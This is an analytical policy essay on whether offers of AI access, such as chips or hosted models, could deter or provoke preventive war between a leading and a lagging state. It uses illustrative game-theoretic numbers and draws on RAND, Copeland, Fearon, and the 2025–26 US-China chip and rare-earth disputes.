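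In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mueller's colleague Mazarr doubts that any single moment will give one state complete dominance, and he expects AI to advance in many small steps and unevenly across fields. He says that, by most reports, Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual. He also says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

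Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see a greater danger in a race, which they think risks defeat by a rival, war, and the loss of human control over AI. Automated weapons could lead to war by leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each overestimate their chances and both choose to fight. If AI began to improve itself quickly, one state might gain a decisive advantage before the others could respond. Even a baseless fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack.

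Assured AI access could reduce the fear of a sudden shift in power, but it would not slow down automated weapons, and it might do little to help governments judge each other's strength.

Mazarr disagrees with Rendall and colleagues mostly about how fast AI will progress. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible, because AI agents now do so much of the engineering work on new AI. If they are right, Burdette and Demelash's own variables point to more danger. Burdette, Mueller and Mazarr have all worked on these questions at RAND and have written together, so their agreement counts for less than three independent findings would. Nobody has evidence from an actual AGI race, and the case for a low probability of war depends heavily on nuclear deterrence and on AI progress being slow enough for governments to adjust.

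### Losing access and being dominated

A lagging state may fear that the leading state will cut off its access to AI and leave its economy to decline. It may also fear that the leading state will become strong enough to dictate terms, whether or not trade continues. Copeland writes mainly about the fear of losing trade, while Fearon's account of preventive war is mainly about the fear of domination.

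Assured access directly addresses a lagging state's fear of losing AI. If its leaders believe the supply will last, they have no economic decline to escape by fighting. Assured access does much less to reduce their fear of domination. If a country's hospitals, factories and schools all ran well on another country's AI, its people might be richer than ever, but its government could still have to give way when the other country demanded territory or the end of an alliance.

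Access gives a lagging state some protection against domination. A richer state can spend more on defence, and chips or model weights would let it build its own AI systems and narrow the gap. But the leading state could share generously and still keep its newest systems, especially its military ones, to itself. A state strong enough to dominate another could also cut off the other's access with little fear of the consequences. So a government that expects to be dominated has reason to lower its estimate of p as well.

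A promise of restraint would address the fear of domination more directly than access would. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. If adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it against them, making the promise believable would take a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. According to the paper, adversaries would more realistically be unsure, and reassurance could then keep their concern below the level at which they would start a preventive war.

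Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to show visible restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that other countries do not expect it to subjugate them. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons already protect China from the worst forms of domination. A larger share of what its leaders still have to fear would then be economic, so access would do more to reassure them. A lagging state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would have much more to fear from domination, so a promise of chips would reassure it less.

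### A state that is far behind

An example with illustrative numbers shows when an offer of access could change a decision for war. Suppose a lagging state expects a future worth 80 if it stays at peace without access, because it is falling further behind each year. Lasting access would raise this to 105. If the state came to depend on access and then lost it, its future would be worth 70, and by then it would be too weak to gain anything by fighting. Fighting now is worth 85, after allowing for the costs and the chance of defeat.

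If the leading state refuses access, the lagging state prefers war, since 85 is more than 80. If the leading state offers access, peace is worth:

105p + 70(1 − p) = 70 + 35p

This is more than 85 when p is above 15/35, or about 0.43, so the leaders don't have to be confident that the promise will be kept. They can even think it slightly more likely to be broken.

The lagging state here would fight if it got no access at all, unlike State Y in the earlier illustration of the theory, for which only dependence on trade could make war attractive. An offer of access therefore can't make the lagging state more likely to fight at the time, because if it disbelieves the offer, it will do what it would have done anyway. War could still become attractive later if the state accepted the offer, built its economy around the supply and then lost confidence that the supply would continue.

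The offer also makes no difference if war is a very good or a very bad option. With p at 0.6, access is worth 91, so the offer prevents war only if fighting is worth between 80 and 91. Below 80, the state stays at peace without access, and above 91 it fights despite the offer. If Burdette and Demelash are right that war is unlikely, and Fearon is right that nuclear weapons make it extremely destructive, a war is probably worth less than 80 to most governments most of the time. Access would then do little to prevent a full-scale war, which was already unlikely.

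Assured access might do more to prevent smaller attacks than to prevent war. Mueller's definition of preventive attack includes cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers, which would bring the attacker much smaller losses than a war. A lagging state that would never consider bombing data centres might still find these smaller attacks worthwhile. Losing access would be a substantial penalty for such an attack, but the leading state can punish the attacker this way only if it can identify them.

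The example so far includes only the fear of losing access. Suppose the leading state might also come to dominate the lagging one, which would leave the lagging state with 40, whatever it had been promised. The table gives the highest chance of domination at which the lagging state would still choose peace over a war worth 85. The second row is for a state that domination would leave with 65, perhaps because its nuclear weapons limit what the leading state can demand.

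| Value of the lagging state's position if dominated | Highest chance if access is certain to last | Highest chance if p is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 31% | 17% |
| 65 | 50% | 32% |

In the first case, leaders who see a 40 per cent chance of domination would go to war even if they were certain of their access, because peace would be worth only 79. Access would do more if the lagging state could use it to narrow the gap and so make domination less likely. If the chance fell from 40 to 25 per cent, peace would be worth almost 89 and the state would not attack.

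### What the leading state could offer

Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack on a country's AI into three strategies. "Protect and preempt" includes defences, such as dispersed data centres and better computer security, and strikes against the attacker's weapons. "Threaten and respond" relies on the fear of retaliation. "Reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive, possibly through joint AI development, technology exchange between American and Chinese firms, and enough openness to allay suspicions of American ambitions.

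He includes rewards because a government deciding whether to attack compares war with the future it expects without one. His example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they were desperate. He thinks China's leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

The strategies can also work together, because defences and threats reduce the value of fighting and rewards increase the value of peace. In the far-behind example, if the leading state protected its data centres well enough to cut the value of fighting from 85 to 82, the lagging state would choose peace at any p above 0.34, instead of 0.43. A leading state whose promises were not very believable could partly make up for that by being harder to attack.

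Mueller doubts that rewards would work well between the United States and China now, because of their intense rivalry, but thinks they may work better with other countries. A state cannot change its reputation quickly, and foreign governments will notice any action that confirms their suspicions. Promises of rewards can also be hard to believe. He therefore expects rewards to work best when the benefits keep coming, depend on good behaviour and leave neither side much reason to break the deal. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would offer early access to the commercial benefits of AI, and insights into what it can do, to countries that accept common safety standards and inspections.

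A share of the winnings could also weaken the drive to be first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals who can each deploy AGI early, at the risk of a catastrophe that would harm both. The catastrophe would hurt each player just as much whichever of them caused it, so its size gives neither a reason to wait. Coming second also earns almost nothing, so both deploy too soon. In the model, a large enough transfer from the winner to the loser removes the pressure to deploy early.

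Suppose the prize is 100. If the winner keeps it all, coming first instead of second is worth 100. If the winner has to hand over 30, it is worth only 40, the difference between 70 and 30. Tan's model covers premature deployment and does not include war. But a lagging state would also weigh the value of coming second against an attack, so a believable promise to share the winner's gains should reduce both the temptation to deploy too early and the temptation to attack.

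Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a more specific bargain between a leader and a laggard. Both do research over many rounds without knowing when the next discovery will come. Each discovery adds to a player's stock of knowledge and brings an immediate benefit, but some turn out to harm everyone when a player first uses them. The first player to accumulate enough knowledge develops "transformative" AI and gains a large advantage at the other's expense. The leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

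Both sides can gain from a deal that gives the laggard access to the leader's AI. The laggard learns without repeating the leader's research or mistakes, and the leader faces less pressure to rush. Whether they can agree depends on how far apart they are. When small advances in AI bring little immediate benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances are more valuable and being first to transformative AI also matters a great deal, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Under some conditions, therefore, a deal requires a gap that is neither too large nor too small.

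Stafford and Trager also explain why the leader could not just pay the laggard to stay out of the race. If it paid a lump sum, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If it paid in instalments, it would have no reason to continue once the laggard could no longer catch up. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that knowledge-sharing deals can work even if neither side can perfectly monitor the other.

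A promise to let a rival use a hosted AI system resembles the instalments in the model, because the rival would keep little that helped it compete if the service ended. Sharing research results would do more to hold the leader to its promise, but it would also give away more of the lead.

The bargain might also make the leader less likely to attack, because a laggard that had stopped trying to build AGI would not threaten the leader's monopoly. However, a country that sees AGI as decisive might never agree to stop, and the model does not include war as an option for either player.

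Stafford and Trager cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and received help with civilian nuclear technology. About forty countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think the civilian help was an important factor for countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, though they accept that American and other allied protection also played a part. China, which already has nuclear weapons and an advanced AI industry, would be giving up something it is much better able to build than most of the treaty's members were to build nuclear weapons.

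Copeland's advice on China is more limited than any of these proposals. In the 2025 Odd Lots podcast interview *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War*, he recommends that the United States avoid separating the two economies and keep China's leaders optimistic about trade. He says that China's exports and imports equal 38 per cent of its GDP and that its government needs the growth to keep order at home. A full separation might shrink China's economy by 15 to 17 per cent.

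He thinks China's leaders are very unlikely to attack Taiwan while they have so much trade to lose. He admits that this trade helps China gain on the United States, but considers that a lesser evil than pushing China into hostility. He would judge a state like Hitler's Germany differently, since he thinks its rivals should not have helped it grow.

But Copeland also wants to keep restricting sales of the most advanced technology to China. He thinks the restrictions have slowed China down, and he notes that China was already trying to make its own chips before they began. In an August 2022 essay, written before the first broad controls, he had advised reassuring China that Taiwanese chips would keep coming.

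Copeland's advice to keep trade open while restricting advanced chips is hard to reconcile with his point in the interview that the particular product matters, because petrol is a tiny part of a car's weight but the car will not run without it. If China's leaders think a modern economy depends on advanced chips in the same way, plentiful trade in other goods may not make up for losing them. His advice works best if they see the restrictions as an expensive delay that Chinese industry can eventually overcome, and worst if they think AI will decide the balance of power before that happens.

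### Sharing with a state that might attack

The main objection to sharing AI is that it could give a rival better means of attack. Mueller accepts this, saying that sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion and hostility but will also tend to increase its offensive capability. Zeng found a similar problem with ordinary trade, which can lose its peaceful effect when it strengthens the weaker side.

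In the far-behind example, suppose that access improves the lagging state's army so much that fighting after a cut-off would be worth 90, when the state would otherwise have been too weak to fight. Waiting is then worth 90 + 15p, which is more than 85 for any p, so the state has no reason to attack at once. But if the leading state ends the access, the lagging state will fight, because 90 is better than 70. By granting access, the leading state avoids a war now but risks one later against a stronger opponent. If the shared technology raised the value of fighting above 105, the lagging state would attack even if it expected its access to last.

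A leading state would prefer to share things that make a rival richer without making its army much stronger. Finished medicines fit that description fairly well. Chips and model weights are much riskier, because their owner can use them for weapons research as well as medicine. But a lagging state that feared domination would want chips and weights most, because they would help it keep up. Medicines might reassure a government mainly worried about its economy, but they would do little for one that expected to face a much stronger army.

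Mueller does not think any strategy can remove this conflict, because a state can't make itself as safe as possible from attack and also as vulnerable as possible in order to reassure its rival. He recommends starting with the measures that cause the least conflict. Dispersing and protecting data centres threatens nobody, and neither does getting better at tracing cyberattacks. Some kinds of reassurance, such as talks about shared AI risks, don't require a state to give up any technology or protection. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military power of AGI, since a frightened rival is harder to reassure. But he doubts the American government can do much to quieten companies trying to attract investors.

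In a later report, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put more weight on resilience. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes. These defences would also make sharing less dangerous, because a rival would gain less from using shared technology in an attack.

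The objection is weaker for an attack on the leading state itself. If Fearon is right that AGI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, some shared chips will not let a lagging state conquer the United States. The chips could matter more in a regional war. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, though he expects AGI to favour the defender in most conventional fighting. China would probably lose access to American AI in a war over Taiwan, but its leaders might decide they could do without it if they expected the fighting to be short.

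## How revocable AI access could give a state reason to attack early

In the far-behind example, the lagging state accepted AI access if it thought the access had a better than 43 per cent chance of lasting. To judge that chance, its leaders have to ask what the leading state would gain by cutting off access, and whether it would gain more once the lagging state depended on that access.

### Why a leading state might end the access

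Once a company has built a factory to supply a single customer, that customer can demand a lower price. The company will probably agree, because the factory is worth little without that customer. Economists call this hold-up. *States Held Hostage* (Carnegie 2014) applies the idea to governments, which may demand political concessions instead of a lower price. A state that foresees such demands may decide against an investment that would otherwise have been worthwhile.

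The far-behind example shows how large the demands could be, though its numbers are only illustrative. Lasting access is worth 105 to the lagging state and fighting now is worth 85, so at first it would give up at most 20 for access. Once it has built its economy around a hosted AI service, losing the service would leave it with 70, so it would give up as much as 35 to keep it. Leaders who expected the leading state to demand the full 35 would expect to end up with 70, which is less than the 85 from fighting now. They would rather fight at once, even if they were certain that nobody would switch the service off.

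Carnegie tested her argument on the World Trade Organization, whose rules make it harder for members to hold each other up. Membership increased trade most between politically dissimilar states. It also raised investment in fixed capital and trade in goods that rely heavily on contracts. These results suggest that some states had avoided trade and investment out of fear of hold-up, which is a much milder response than war.

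Control of a network can give a government similar power over many countries at once. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how international finance and the internet came to run through a few hubs. Companies tend to join the network that most others already use, so the hubs grow and become hard to replace. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and can shut an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect").

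To cut off access, a state needs both legal authority and institutions that can use it. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, both to collect information and to cut countries off. The United States also collected enormous amounts of information through the internet, but in 2019 it had no institution that could make its internet companies cut other countries off. For AI, it now has one in the Commerce Department, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

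A country that hosts AI models for others could use both effects, because the company running a model can record what a foreign ministry or a weapons laboratory asks it and can also cut off access. Leaders who relied on a rival's models for sensitive work might worry about being monitored as much as about being cut off. Farrell and Newman note that today's oil market has too many sellers for anyone to have this kind of control. Advanced chips have few makers, so their market is closer to the oil market of 1941, which the United States dominated.

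A leading state might also end access because the lagging state was catching up. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Richard Maass asks why a rational supplier would trade at all, a question that is harder to answer for AI than for most goods. He argues that the supplier's leverage offsets the buyer's gains only if the supplier periodically uses it to take back those gains. A supplier that never did so would keep losing ground and might eventually start a preventive war itself.

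Copeland replies that a supplier will not necessarily cut the buyer off, and that he was describing what the buyer might fear. But that fear is enough to lower p. Maass also suggests that a supplier might accept a relative loss to gain on a third state that worries it more, or to avoid being left behind when other countries are trading. These reasons can disappear. An American government that sold chips to China mainly to keep customers from Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, would have less reason to go on selling if Huawei fell far behind.

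Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for limiting a rival's supply. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants the United States to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres and prevent distillation. (The Commerce Department moved to restrict access to the data centres six months later.) Anthropic thinks these steps may let the United States lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when it expects transformative AI to have arrived. It says that the Chinese government already uses AI for repression and that a close race would push companies on both sides to neglect safety. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks they would go best if the United States were far ahead.

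On this reasoning, the case for cutting China off grows stronger as China approaches the American frontier. Chinese officials can read this argument, and it gives them a reason to expect that their access to American AI will not last. Anthropic counts an overwhelming American advantage as "a powerful deterrent to aggression". That may be true once the advantage exists, but until then, Chinese leaders who expected it would be in the position of Fearon's declining state, with more to gain by fighting now than by waiting for the terms a much stronger rival would offer.

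In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds it hard to imagine any promise that would bind the United States after it had gained a decisive strategic advantage, because international pressure would no longer work on it. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field.) Delaney also says the United States might leave a weaker China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from very fast growth at home and sacrifice trade. A leader far enough ahead would also have less to fear from a customer's growth, so it might keep selling access for the money. The danger of a cut-off may therefore be greatest while the leader could still lose its lead.

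### Working backwards from a cut-off

Before accepting access, the lagging state's leaders need to work out what they would do if they lost it, which depends on what they would still have.

Suppose the leading state offers a hosted service. After a cut-off, war would be worth only 65 to the lagging state, because its army and factories would have come to rely on the service. Submitting would be worth 70, so it would submit. The threshold for p is therefore still 0.43, and if p is lower, the lagging state attacks before it becomes dependent. It can't usefully accept the service and attack later, because the leading state would switch the service off as soon as the fighting began.

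Now suppose the lagging state is offered chips that it would own. The chips would keep working after a cut-off, so war would then be worth 80, compared with 70 for submitting. Accepting the chips is worth 105p + 80(1 − p), or 80 + 25p, which is more than the 85 from attacking early if p is above 0.2. The state therefore attacks early only if it is very pessimistic about the supply, but it would still fight if the supply ended.

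The far-behind state would have gone to war without an offer, so either kind of access can only delay or prevent a war. But a state that could get 90 on its own would not start a war worth 85. With p at 0.6, accepting chips is worth 95 to this state, so it accepts and takes on a 40 per cent chance of a cut-off followed by war. It would not have faced that risk if it had refused the chips.

The table compares the two states. It assumes that the leaders' estimate of p is accurate and does not change after they accept.

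| Lagging state | Offer | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind (80 without access) | None | War now | War now | War now |
| Far behind (80 without access) | Hosted service | War now | No war | No war |
| Far behind (80 without access) | Chips | 70% chance of war later | 40% chance of war later | 10% chance of war later |
| Manages alone (90 without access) | None | No war | No war | No war |
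| Manages alone (90 without access) | Hosted service | Refuses, no war | No war | No war |
| Manages alone (90 without access) | Chips | Refuses, no war | 40% chance of war later | 10% chance of war later |

For the state that manages alone, chips are most likely to lead to war when its leaders are moderately hopeful that access will last. If p is below 0.4, they refuse the chips, and if p is close to 1, a cut-off is unlikely. If p is just above 0.4, they accept and face a nearly 60 per cent chance of war later. The risk is higher than they think if they overestimate p. For example, leaders who put p at 0.6 when the real chance was 0.3 would accept the chips and face a 70 per cent chance of war.

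The risk of war depends heavily on how much peace would be worth after the chips stopped coming. The example values it at 70, the same as after losing a hosted service, but chips that still worked would help the economy as well as the army. If peace after a cut-off were worth 82, the state would not fight for 80, and accepting chips would carry no risk of war. The value of fighting would also fall as the chips aged and the leading state installed newer ones, so a state that meant to fight over a cut-off would want to do so soon afterwards.

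A state that has accepted access can have reason to attack earlier if it comes to doubt that the access will last. Suppose the state for which managing alone was worth 90 accepts chips, adapts to them, and then sees its supplier's legislature draft a ban. Its leaders lower p from 0.6 to 0.15. Continued peace is now worth 83.75, and the state can no longer go back to 90. If an attack with its current chips is still worth 85, it attacks before the supply stops. Without the offer, this state would never have had a reason to fight.

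A hosted service creates this danger mainly while the state is still adapting to it. Suppose the far-behind state is halfway through adapting, war is still worth 80, and p falls to 0.2. Peace is then worth 77, so the state attacks before it becomes fully dependent. Once it depends fully on the service, war is worth only 65, and the state has no good alternative to staying with the service.

The leading state can also anticipate its rival's response. If it knows that a rival with chips would fight over a cut-off, it has a strong reason to keep the supply going, so p should be higher for chips than for a hosted service. But the same knowledge could persuade it not to sell chips and to offer instead a service it could end safely, which is the kind of access a wary rival would be least willing to accept.

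### Refusing, hedging and stealing

In the argument so far, the lagging state can only submit or fight. Real states have other choices, most of which make an early attack less attractive.

A state that can manage alone can refuse the offer. If it would have 90 without access, it should refuse a hosted service if p is below 0.57 and chips if p is below 0.4. Carnegie's evidence suggests that states often stay out of arrangements that would expose them to hold-up, and Chinese officials have discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that were on sale. Refusing doesn't help the far-behind state, because it would have only 80 without access.

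The far-behind state can also accept the service and pay for a domestic alternative. Suppose the alternative costs 3 while the foreign supply lasts, leaving the state with 102 instead of 105, but raises its position after a cut-off from 70 to 78. Waiting is then worth 78 + 24p, and the state attacks early only if p is below 0.29 instead of 0.43. Leaders who put p above about 0.73 would not think the alternative worth buying, so a state whose leaders have been confident for years may have none ready when they lose that confidence.

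China has long been trying to build an alternative. Farrell and Newman report that a short-lived American ban on supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, appears to have made the Chinese government reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Anthropic plays down the effect of such bans on China's plans, noting that China's large chip programmes began years before the American controls on advanced chips. Both accounts can be right, since a cut-off can make a government try harder without making it succeed. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. If that is right, domestic chips would replace only a small part of a large American supply.

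Hedging can also make the supplier suspicious. If a leading state sees its customer building a replacement, it may conclude that the customer will soon stop needing it and that it should use its leverage while it still can. The customer would be wise to present its domestic industry as a modest precaution, but the supplier may not believe this.

A third choice is to take the technology without permission. Delaney thinks China may expect to follow closely behind the United States, partly by stealing model weights. If it could keep up even while AI improved very quickly, the United States would never gain a large lead and China would have no need to attack. But Delaney adds that China might have too few chips to compete even with the same models.

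Anthropic describes several other unofficial routes. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Chinese developers have also opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers for distillation. The leading state can't end this supply with an announcement, because it first has to find the smugglers and the fake accounts. Theft and smuggling therefore partly protect the lagging state against a cut-off of official access.

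Closing these routes would slow China's progress, as intended, but it would also leave China with fewer ways to respond short of force. Anthropic's argument leaves out this drawback. The drawback is small if China's leaders would never attack anyway, or if the stolen technology would have made an attack more dangerous.

### China's rare-earth controls

A dependent state may also be able to cut off something its supplier needs. China has done this to the United States with rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for motors, electronics and weapons.

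China had already used other minerals in this way. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to the Biden administration's expanded chip controls (Hong Kong Economic Journal, 2026). Its first rare-earth controls came in April 2025, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). They covered seven elements, and the law firm Pillsbury lists permanent magnets among the affected products.

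By June the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was saying that China had "cornered the market" and put the United States in a "crunch", as quoted in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, from Henry Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter. Farrell and Newman thought the United States was easing its own threats so that other countries would not cripple parts of its economy. The administration's decision in July to allow H20 sales to China again fits their account, though another possible reason is that Nvidia had been losing a large market.

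The dispute grew again in the autumn. On 29 September the United States announced an "affiliates rule" that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. On 9 October China announced new controls on rare earths, lithium batteries and related equipment. According to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025), the controls covered products containing even traces of certain rare earths. The United States then threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from November.

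Officials from both governments met in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Caixin's *Energy Insider* (2025) reports that China suspended the October controls for a year and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for the same period. They also suspended port fees on each other's ships. Fortune (2025) adds that the United States dropped its planned 100 per cent tariff. The White House said the deal would effectively remove the April controls as well.

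The dispute went from a new American restriction to a truce in a month, without either side using force. Each step provoked a larger one, as in a trade-security spiral, but the larger steps would have hurt both countries, which gave them a reason to stop. Japan had no comparable leverage over the United States in 1941.

China's pressure won back only some of the access the country had lost. The United States suspended its newest restriction, but Blackwell chips remained off limits. The truce was also temporary. On 9 November 2026, the day before the truce was due to end, China extended its suspension of the October controls by only two months, to 10 January. Later that month, a few days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States announced its rule on rented computing. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead, saying the rule broke the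 two presidents' understanding.

After the summit the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that China would have to ship rare earths faster and in larger amounts before the United States would consider extending the agreement beyond 10 January (EconoTimes, *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension*, 2026). On 24 November China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, again for only two months (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). Each government was still supplying the other, but under promises that would expire within weeks, so neither had much reason to expect the supply to last.

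Counter-pressure could still remove much of the reason for an early attack. Suppose the far-behind state depends on a hosted service and, if cut off, has an even chance of regaining access by withholding something its supplier needs. A cut-off then leaves it with an expected 87.5, halfway between 105 and 70. That is more than the 85 it would get by fighting now, so it would accept the service whatever its estimate of p. If its chance of regaining access is only 20 per cent, a cut-off leaves it with an expected 77, and it attacks early if it puts p below about 0.29.

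This works only while the leading state needs the goods. Rubio wanted the United States to become more self-reliant, and if it finds other sources of rare earths, China will lose leverage. Chinese leaders who expected to lose it might want to use it soon.

Expectations about AI could also weaken counter-pressure. Farrell's newsletter draws on interviews by Graham Webster, who found that some Biden officials thought AI was close to a point that could bring major military and economic advantages. Farrell suspects they mostly had self-improving AI in mind. If the United States got there first, the leverage it had lost over China would hardly matter. A leader who believed this might put up with a year or two of shortages, just when the lagging state most needed its counter-pressure to work.

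Farrell doubted in 2025 that AGI was near. Progress since then has made this gamble more plausible, and a leading state willing to take it would be harder to deter from cutting off access.

### Have states fought over denied technology?

Japan is still the clearest example of a great power that went to war after a cut-off, in its case of oil. Maass summarises Copeland's cases as disputes over threatened access to raw materials, investments and markets, with no mention of technology. But Copeland was not looking specifically for wars over technology, so the omission is weak evidence that none have happened.

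Some well-known denials of technology have not led to war. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War, and the Soviet Union relied on espionage and its own research. China has faced American controls on advanced chips since 2022 and has responded with smuggling, domestic investment and controls on its own mineral exports. Both countries and their suppliers had nuclear weapons for nearly all of this time, so fear of nuclear war may have mattered more than the value of the technology.

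The threat of losing access to a network has at least led to talk of war. In 2015, Western governments were considering cutting Russia off from SWIFT, the bank messaging network, because of the conflict in Ukraine. Farrell and Newman quote the head of VTB, a large Russian bank, as saying that this would mean the countries were "on the verge of war" or in a cold war. He may have said this to deter the sanctions. Russia responded mainly by looking for ways to depend less on the dollar.

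Wars to stop another country from acquiring a technology are easier to find. The usual example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, in which the stronger state feared the other side's progress and attacked. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a state protecting a monopoly on AGI is the likelier attacker. It also means the lagging state has more to fear than losing access, because a leading state worried enough to cut it off might be worried enough to attack its AI industry.

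A lagging state could also attack to slow its rival down. Delaney lists possible Chinese actions against American AI in order of severity, from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to nuclear weapons. He estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would act and delay American AI by at least six months. The chance of both is therefore about 42 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses. They count cyberattacks as well as missiles, so a full-scale war could still be unlikely.

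Delaney expects China to start with the milder actions, which would leave time to negotiate. AI access could end at about the same point in a crisis. A government that had just lost its access might see sabotage as a fair reply, while its rival might see the sabotage as an attack on its economy and armed forces.

War is also a poor way to recover lost access to AI. Japan could hope to capture oil wells and pump from them within two years, or even months. A state that seized Taiwan's chip factories would need working machines, spare parts and engineers, and many of the machines come from countries the attack would alarm. Anthropic argues that China can't yet make enough good chips at home without foreign equipment and maintenance, and capturing a factory would not supply either. An attack over AI would therefore make more sense to leaders who wanted to hold back a rival they feared than to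 leaders who only wanted their supply restored.

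## Ways to make a promise of AI access hard to withdraw

A leading state that wants its rival to expect lasting access can arrange to lose something if it breaks its promise, or give up the ability to break it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest sort such arrangements into five kinds. They write about restraint, meaning a promise not to threaten a rival's survival, and do not discuss promises to keep supplying AI. But a state might later gain by breaking either promise, so the same arrangements can be tried with promises of access.

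In their model, an adversary holds back from preventive war only if the chance that the other state will turn on it is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss if the other state does turn on it. In the far-behind example, lasting access is worth 105 to the lagging state, so it would lose 20 by going to war (105 less 85) and 35 if its access were cut off (105 less 70). It can therefore accept up to a 57 per cent chance of a cut-off without going to war, which is equivalent to the 43 per cent threshold for p. The highest chance of domination it could accept was only 31 per cent, so a promise of access can be much less believable than a promise of restraint and still prevent a war.

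### Why a penalty agreed today may not be enough

Patell and Guest describe two difficulties that affect most of the tools. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty has to be large compared with what the leading state would gain by breaking its word years from now, when AI may have made it far richer and stronger.

Suppose the lagging state's leaders think that ending access could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the leading state, with every value equally likely, and that breaking the promise would carry a penalty of 50. The leading state would keep the promise whenever the gain was below 50, so p is 0.5 and the far-behind state accepts the offer. If its leaders expect the maximum gain to grow to 300, the same penalty gives a p of only 0.17, and they attack. They can foresee this growth when the two governments sign the agreement, so the penalty has to match the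 future gain from the start.

The other difficulty is the type shift problem. Game theorists call a state's underlying aims its "type", which is fixed in standard models. But new leaders take office, sitting leaders change their minds, and a government may grow more ambitious as overwhelming power comes within its reach. Suppose each new government has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the promise it inherits. After three changes of government p is 0.51, and after four it is 0.41, which is too low for the far-behind state. A single government can also change its mind, as the Trump administration did twice over H20 chips between April and July 2025.

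### What the leading state could do

A state ties its hands by arranging to face a penalty only if it breaks its promise. The leading state could announce its promise publicly, sign supply contracts with heavy damages, or pass a law requiring a legislative vote to end shipments. Each measure raises p to the extent that the rival thinks the penalty would deter a cut-off.

Patell and Guest doubt that the penalty for breaking the promise would be large enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gains by it. Delaney's point about international pressure also applies, since a state with an overwhelming lead could ignore such pressure. Access has one advantage over restraint, which is that companies in the leading state lose customers in a cut-off and will lobby against it. But Nvidia's interest in selling the H20 did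 not prevent the halt in sales in 2025.

The leading state pays sunk costs at once and installment costs over time, and it pays both whether or not it keeps its promise. It might build data centres for the rival's companies, for example, and then pay engineers every year to maintain them. This spending would show that the state is sincere only if an insincere state wouldn't do the same. Patell and Guest show that, in their setting, a state that secretly means to exploit its advantage gains even more than a sincere one from avoiding an early war, so it will pay too. The problem is worse with access, because a state that planned to cut its rival off once the rival was dependent would willingly pay for the data centres that made it dependent. Neither kind of cost should therefore change p much.

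Spending of this sort helps more when it would lose its value if trade stopped, as with a chip factory designed only for the rival's market, because the state would then also lose money by withdrawing access. Yearly payments help in another way, because the rival can see from a missed payment that something has changed before the service ends. The rival then has time to negotiate or find another supplier, but also to prepare an attack.

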